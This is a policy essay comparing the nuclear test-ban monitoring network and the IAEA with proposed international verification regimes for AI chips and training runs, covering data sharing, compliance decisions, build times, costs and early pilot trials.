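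MIRI's preparatory stages only partly resemble the test ban's early start, because the test ban's signatories agreed on the whole treaty before building the monitoring network. Under MIRI's design, the United States and China would first exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and tell each other about large training runs. They would then test ways of verifying chip use, and the full institution would come later.

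Most designs seem to leave out help for national analysis centers. MIRI's draft lets a government seek outside help to find chip clusters in its own territory, but it has no program to help members check the monitoring body's work.

### Who would see the raw data?

No AI design clearly adopts equal access to monitoring data, one of the test ban's most distinctive features. Andersson Sundén and colleagues call for multilateral information sharing to build trust, but do not specify whether members would receive raw readings or only summaries.

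MIRI's draft comes closest, because the United States and China would receive everything its technical body learned, unfiltered. Other countries would have no such right, so if the two powers agreed to overlook a violation, nobody else would have the evidence to object.

Cankaya's scheme for existing data centers shares one principle with the test ban, that the owner and the verifier would each check results on their own computers, but the confidential data would stay sealed inside the building. The certification plan by Trager and colleagues goes furthest in restricting access to data, and would normally keep company data even from the international body.

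Designers have good reasons to limit access, because data center readings can reveal much more than seismic ones. An hourly power reading would be fairly safe to share, but it could not distinguish training from other steady loads. The program by Kimpson and colleagues needed 172,800 readings a day. Readings this frequent might also show a competitor when a company started a training run, how long it lasted and how often it failed. Data that is safe to share with every member may therefore lack the detail needed to show a violation.

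The number of members matters too. Suppose that each member independently has a 1 percent chance each year of leaking sensitive readings. With two members, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent. With as many members as the test ban has signatories, it is:

1 − 0.99¹⁸⁷ ≈ 0.85

A monitoring body could compromise by giving every member hourly readings and releasing detailed ones only in a dispute, to the accused country, the accuser and a few others. It could share detailed readings from publicly owned supercomputers with everyone from the start, since these usually have fewer commercial secrets. This compromise would still be weaker than the test ban's rule, because a government outside the dispute could not check the secretariat's analysis and might suspect that the secretariat had missed other violations.

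### Who would decide that a country had cheated?

The test ban's secretariat supplies evidence, and governments decide whether a violation occurred. MIRI's draft formally divides the work in a similar way, with the technical body collecting the data and the Executive Council deciding whether a member had broken the rules. But the technical body would also make many judgments of its own, and could refuse permission for a training run or pause one because the model showed worrying abilities. The test ban's secretariat never has to make such decisions, because the treaty bans all nuclear explosions.

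The IAEA has more power to judge compliance. Baker explains that it can, in principle, report a country to the UN Security Council when it cannot verify that the country is complying, even without proof that the country has diverted nuclear material. In practice, it seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

Applied to AI, the IAEA's rule would give the owner of a data center a good reason to let inspectors in, because the owner would have to prove its innocence. An owner can nearly always offer an innocent explanation for a strange reading, so a secretariat that only passed on the readings would leave rivals to argue about them indefinitely. However, the United States and China would be much less likely to join a body that could report them for failing to prove they had done nothing wrong.

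The Uppsala proposal's automatic trigger is a middle way, because a rule that governments had agreed in advance would start the inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. Somebody would still have to interpret what the inspectors found, and how much judgment that took would depend on what the treaty banned. Whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain, but deciding whether a model is dangerous takes judgment, and experts often disagree. A secretariat that does not judge would therefore work much better under a treaty with numerical limits than under one that tried to ban dangerous capabilities.

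### Why is the IAEA the usual model?

The IAEA is a popular model partly because it is familiar, particularly since OpenAI's leaders made the comparison in 2023. But there are also good practical reasons to prefer it.

Unlike a nuclear explosion, a training run is hard to identify from outside, so a verifier usually has to enter the building. The IAEA has decades of experience with on-site inspection, and according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities.

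AI chips also resemble nuclear material in that a country may own them legally but could misuse them. A chip register would need accounting much like the IAEA's, which aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. The test ban has no equivalent because it does not track stocks of any kind.

Trade secrets are another reason. Nuclear companies worried about industrial espionage long before AI companies did, and Japan pressed for especially strict rules against disclosure by IAEA inspectors. Baker quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated leak of trade secrets since 1970. Member states also escort inspectors and examine their equipment when it arrives. An AI company would find these precautions far more reassuring than a rule that gave every member the raw data.

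The IAEA has already found a way to deal with Taiwan's awkward status. Although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. MIRI's draft suggests a similar arrangement for chip factories. China might still object, but negotiators would have a working example.

The IAEA is weakest at finding undeclared sites. Baker concludes that it depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find them, and the failures in Iraq and elsewhere show what can happen without those tips. The test ban's network is good at detecting undeclared activity, so the Uppsala proposal reasonably combines the two approaches. But grid and customs data are a poor substitute for seismic waves. They would mostly help an AI body decide where to send its inspectors, after which it would have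 to work much like the IAEA.

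## How long did the test-ban network take to build, and what does that imply for AI?

The secretariat that builds the nuclear test ban's monitoring network started work on 17 March 1997. By the end of 2025, almost 29 years later, it had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations. An AI monitoring body that took that long would be useless. Such a body could avoid much of the construction work, because data centers already have power, roads and fast connections, but it would face the same political problems as the test ban. It would also start with less mature technology, since scientists had spent two decades preparing the test-ban network before governments signed the treaty.

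### Preparation before the treaty

On 19 September 1957, the United States carried out the first underground nuclear explosion that released no radioactivity. Only seismic waves could reveal such a test from a distance, and experts disagreed about how far away instruments could detect them. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced a maximum of 400 kilometers. After scientists objected, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometers based on a doubtful recording from Alaska (Console 2025, *The GSE Story*).

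Experts from several countries met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study whether they could detect violations of a test ban. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismic sensors. The network would have recognized 90 percent of the earthquakes that were as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have had to investigate the rest, which Soviet experts estimated at 20 events a year and American experts at 100.

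Nobody built these stations, but Console thinks they could have monitored the whole world down to about magnitude 3 instead of magnitude 4, a tenfold difference in ground motion. Governments therefore had a promising technical plan almost 40 years before the treaty.

Expert meetings continued until 1973, when two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would not produce anything concrete. They wanted a continuous process with a clear mandate from governments. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from the United States, the Soviet Union and allies of both. It was to specify a network of existing and planned seismic stations, the links between them, and the data centers that would analyze their readings.

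The group divided the data into two levels. Stations would routinely report a few facts about each signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send full recordings only on request. The early exchanges went by telex over the links that weather services used, at about 80 bits per second:

80 bits per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 bits per byte = 864,000 bytes a day

The network now carries about 40,000 times as much. The slow links greatly restricted what the group could test at first, so it added features as technology improved. It ran three global trials:

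| Trial | What the group tested |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchange of short reports about signals |
| 1991 | Exchange of full recordings as well, with up to four experimental data centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | A prototype of a single international data center in Arlington, with more than 50 countries taking part |

The trials relied mainly on natural earthquakes, so the scientists did not need a treaty or a supply of nuclear explosions. The prototype had been running for 20 months when the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. It started with seismic data and eventually received readings from more than 200 facilities of all four types in the treaty's network. Its software then moved to Vienna in stages, ending in early 2002. Many of the group's scientists later worked for the new organization or represented their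 governments there.

### How quickly did the stations appear?

CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) and its annual report give the recent counts:

| Date | Certified stations |
|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | 291 |
| 30 June 2025 | 292 |
| 31 December 2025 | 293 |

The CTBTO has certified an average of about ten stations a year since March 1997, but only two in the last two and a half years of this period, or 0.8 a year. At that rate, the remaining 28 would take another 35 years.

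That is not a forecast, because eight of the 28 already have their equipment and lack only certification. Two more are under construction, and the CTBTO is negotiating contracts for five. Work on the other 13 has not started.

A certified station does not always work, either. In 2024, the primary seismic stations delivered 87.8 percent of the data they should have, which is equivalent to five or six of the 45 certified stations sending no data at any time. An AI body should therefore report how much usable data it receives, as well as how many data centers it has equipped.

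### Why was it so slow?

The network took so long to build partly because the treaty spreads its stations around the world. Many of the sites are remote and hard to reach, which the CTBTO says creates major engineering and logistical challenges.

Agreements with the host states also come slowly. CTBTO completed only one in 2025, with Indonesia.

Politics seems to be the main obstacle to completing the last stations. The CTBTO credits political agreements and outreach for recent progress in countries where little or nothing had happened before. Even with enough money and equipment, it cannot build on a government's territory without consent.

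Certification adds time after a station's equipment is in place, and later changes to the station require more checks. In 2025, CTBTO certified one new station, in China, but had to recheck ten existing ones.

Aging equipment now competes for staff and money. The CTBTO incorporated some stations that countries already operated, which helped it start early. *Navigating the CTBTO*, by Mayhew and Höfter, explains that some of the older facilities are now becoming obsolete. The CTBTO has postponed many replacements and says it can't do so indefinitely. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025.

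Member states disagree about who should pay to maintain the network, and when. Some argue that it does not need full maintenance yet because it is provisional until the treaty takes effect. Others reply that its data is already useful and that neglect would make it far more expensive to repair later. The members aim to decide by consensus, which makes these disputes hard to settle. They froze the budget for 2026 and 2027, with no increase for inflation.

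The lack of a deadline may have mattered as much as any of these. The treaty requires the network to be ready when the treaty takes effect. Its supporters expected that to happen within a few years, according to Bauer and O'Reilly, but it still has not, so there has been no date by which the last stations had to be working.

### What did it cost?

From 1997 to 2025, the organization had total resources of about $3.15 billion. The fund for installing and upgrading stations received $557.57 million of that, or 18 percent, which is about $1.9 million for each of the 301 stations with equipment in place by June 2025. The cost of a new station could be quite different, since the fund also paid for upgrades and some stations already existed. The other 82 percent covered the rest of the organization's work, including data analysis, inspection exercises and administration. The 2025 budget was $139.31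 million, and the secretariat had 340 employees that July.

These sums are small compared with spending on AI. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so $3.15 billion would have bought roughly 100,000 of them, enough for one large data center.

Monitoring AI could still cost more than monitoring nuclear tests. If the world's 20 million frontier AI chips cost as much as H100s, monitoring them would cost over $6 billion even at Cankaya's ideal of 1 percent of the hardware's cost. But Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on a data center's external connections would cost less than 0.01 percent of the site's price. Taps on the much busier internal connections would probably have to be added gradually.

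The test ban's financial accounts suggest that an AI body should budget for decades of operation as well as installation. They give little reason to think money would be the main obstacle for governments that wanted to monitor AI.

### Was the unfinished network useful?

The test ban's network was useful long before it was complete. The prototype in Arlington listed 99,212 events in its bulletins, more than 50 a day, before the Vienna data center took over. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, when the secretariat was less than ten years old, and the unfinished network picked up xenon from the explosion.

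This is encouraging, but gaps in an unfinished AI network would matter more. Several seismic stations can detect the same explosion, so a missing station mainly makes the network less sensitive, whereas a monitor inside a data center covers only that data center.

Suppose that an AI body monitors 90 percent of the world's 20 million frontier chips, about the same share as the test ban has of its stations. If the other 2 million are as fast as an H100 and run together at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, they can perform:

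2,000,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 12 times the compute behind Grok 4. In practice, the unmonitored chips would belong to many owners, who would find it hard to combine them. But if one government that had refused to take part owned them all, 90 percent coverage would not reassure its rivals much.

An unfinished system could still help if it covered the largest sites first. It would confirm what the leading companies were doing there, and a chip register could provide a rough estimate of how much compute was elsewhere.

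### Which delays would an AI body share?

| Cause of delay | Would an AI body share it? |
|---|---|
| Remote sites | Mostly not. Large data centers already have power, fast connections and technical staff |
| Agreements with host states | Yes, although the United States and China could start with each other |
| Politics | Yes, and probably more so, because the equipment would sit beside valuable secrets |
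| Certification | Yes. The equipment would also have to withstand attacks by a site's owner |
| Aging equipment | Yes, and sooner, because companies replace AI hardware every few years |
| No deadline | Only if governments made the same choice again |

Monitoring AI might have the advantage of fewer sites to equip than the test-ban network's 321 stations. If all 20 million frontier chips were in data centers of 100,000 chips each, there would be 200 sites. But if the average site had 10,000 chips, there would be 2,000. AI monitoring would therefore have this advantage only while an agreement concentrated on the biggest data centers, which MIRI's draft would not do.

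The test-ban treaty also fixed its list of 321 monitoring stations in advance, whereas an AI monitoring body would be installing equipment while companies kept building data centers.

AI verification also starts with less mature technology. When the test-ban secretariat opened in 1997, scientists had already tested global seismic monitoring three times. AI engineers have small pilots, such as Amodo's rack of H200s, but have not yet run a trial with rival governments like the one in 1984. Amodo dates the start of the field to a paper published in 2020, a month before GPT-3. By that measure, AI verification is about six years old, younger than the Group of Scientific Experts was at its first trial.

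### How long do the AI designers expect to need?

The published estimates range from weeks to years, partly because they cover different work:

| Design | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya | Adding monitoring equipment to existing data centers | Weeks or months |
| Harack and colleagues | Designing, building and installing devices outside the AI chips | Perhaps as little as several months |
| MIRI's draft | Finding chip clusters and bringing them into declared sites | 120 days, or up to two years if governments phase it in |
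| Harack and colleagues | Verifying rules about AI training and use in data centers | A few years |
| Harack and colleagues | Putting new monitoring features into AI chips | Several years |

The shortest estimate is a target. In the June 2026 working paper, Cankaya argues that deployment should take weeks or months and uses this to rule out designs that need new chips. Cankaya does not forecast how long engineers would take to finish the design. The system also includes physical guards and inspections, and the two countries would have to negotiate access for them.

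Harack and colleagues' estimate of a "few years" covers more of the work but depends on "serious efforts". In their summary, they rate rules about data center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of such efforts. Devices outside the chips could be ready sooner because they are simpler to make. New chip features would take several years, even with a design that rival governments would accept, because the new chips would have to be manufactured and then become a meaningful share of all chips.

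There is little sign yet of that effort. *Fides*, an open-source test version of one monitoring device, cites a progress report by Amodo in which only four of 17 engineering tasks needed for network taps and repeated computations were active.

MIRI's times for locating chips assume that the United States and China have already agreed. The draft's preparatory stages would let governments begin before every method works, but they wouldn't remove the political delay that slowed the test ban.

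The order of the work could matter more than any single estimate. Suppose research takes three years, negotiation two and installation one. Done one after another, they take six years. If negotiation overlaps with the research and both finish together, the system is ready in four. If the research is complete before negotiation starts, the system is ready three years after the negotiators first meet. The test ban's negotiators benefited from research done in advance, though that research took far longer than three years.

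### Would a few years be soon enough?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued for three years, quarterly sales would grow 16-fold:

2^(36 months ÷ 9 months) = 16

A body that added monitors to existing data centers at a steady pace would quickly fall behind. In the example below, the world starts with 100 units of unmonitored computing power, and the total grows at the same rate as sales. One approach adds monitors to 10 units every quarter, while the other requires a monitor on every new chip but leaves existing chips alone.

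| Time | Total computing power | Monitored if the body equips 10 units a quarter | Monitored if every new chip is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 252 | 16% | 60% |
| 2 years | 635 | 13% | 84% |
| 3 years | 1,600 | 8% | 94% |

A rule for new chips would therefore do far more than a steady program of upgrades, if factories could make enough monitoring equipment. But the original 100 units would remain unmonitored, so the body would need to cover them too, perhaps starting with the largest sites.

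The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in 2025 that the compute used to train frontier AI had doubled about every six months for a decade. At that rate, it would grow 64-fold in three years. Monitoring equipment designed for today's largest training run might be too slow, or cover too few buildings, by the time it was ready.

Forecasts of AI progress leave even less time. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Without that delay, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that November, the group's forecasters all thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before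 2028.

If they are right, a system finished three years from now will be too late to verify the most important decisions about AI research. Governments would have to start with inspectors and satellites and improve the checks later. These are forecasts, and the group sharply shortened its own in a single update, so a government shouldn't treat 2027 as a firm date. But having monitoring equipment ready early would do far less harm than having it ready too late.

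*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. On those figures, the two countries could start without the rest of the world, but would have only about two years to extend their monitoring to other developers who could catch up.

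The same draft warns that waiting makes verification harder, since chips may spread to more owners and more companies may learn to make them. It calls for a review of the agreement every three years, rather than every five as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and concedes that even three may be too long. The agency could change technical details between reviews, which would be essential if quarterly chip sales could grow 16-fold in three years.

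### How much can one case show?

The test ban is only one case, and estimates of how long it took vary widely with the starting date. The treaty came 38 years after the Geneva meeting and 20 years after the creation of the Group of Scientific Experts. The secretariat then took almost 29 years to certify 91 percent of its stations. Yet the prototype gathered data from more than 200 facilities within about five years, largely because it could use equipment that countries already had.

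The IAEA's history also suggests caution, since it didn't get its stronger inspection powers until 40 years after it was founded. But neither organization faced a technology that changed as fast as AI, and neither had to finish by a particular date. A deadline might have made the test ban's network much quicker to build, or it might have led governments to accept a smaller network or give up, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

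The test-ban network's history shows that the need for consent can delay a monitoring system long after engineers know how to build it, though it would be a mistake to predict from this that an AI network will take 29 years. The same problem is likely to affect AI monitoring, because every design that puts equipment inside data centers needs permission from the governments and companies that control those centers.

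The test ban also gives a reason to be careful with the phrase "a few years". Its supporters expected the treaty to take effect within that time and wanted the network ready by then. Harack and colleagues, by contrast, are mainly estimating how long a technical program would take, and they say their estimate depends on political will. They could be right about the engineering and still be decades too optimistic about the date.

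### What could begin before a treaty?

Governments created the Group of Scientific Experts 20 years before they had a treaty to verify. An AI group could likewise start without any limit on training runs. It could practice on ordinary training runs, much as the seismologists practiced on earthquakes, and move from simple data to more sensitive data:

1. A few volunteer data centers could report chip numbers and hourly power use in a common format, and each country could analyze the figures independently.

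2. The group could then ask for detailed records of selected training runs, perhaps from publicly owned supercomputers, and check whether its methods identified them correctly.

3. A joint center could process data continuously for a year or more, to show how often equipment failed and how many false alarms it caused.

Unlike an earthquake, a cheating government would try to deceive the monitors. Some of the trials would therefore need a team that tried to hide training runs or attack the equipment, because a successful trial without one would mostly show that the system works when everyone cooperates.

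Harack and colleagues suggest other early work. Engineers could build devices that record network traffic, and test whether the security features in existing AI chips would withstand the best government hackers. Governments could improve their tracking of AI chips and the machines that make them. They could also keep AI data centers away from secret military equipment, which would make later inspections less sensitive. This last step is cheap before construction but may be impossible afterward.

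IFP, an American think tank, recommends a fully verifiable data center and verification research programs at two government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. A complete data center would be a much better test than a few racks, because it would have the internal connections, repairs and staff that a real monitor would have to handle. But Chinese officials could not learn from an American project alone whether they could trust the equipment.

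The Group of Scientific Experts worked under an official mandate, brought together scientists from rival countries, and continued through several changes in political relations. Most AI researchers lack that advantage. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 could set up a similar group. Its members would need permission to exchange test data and enough time to repeat failed experiments, but they would not have to agree on what a future treaty should ban.
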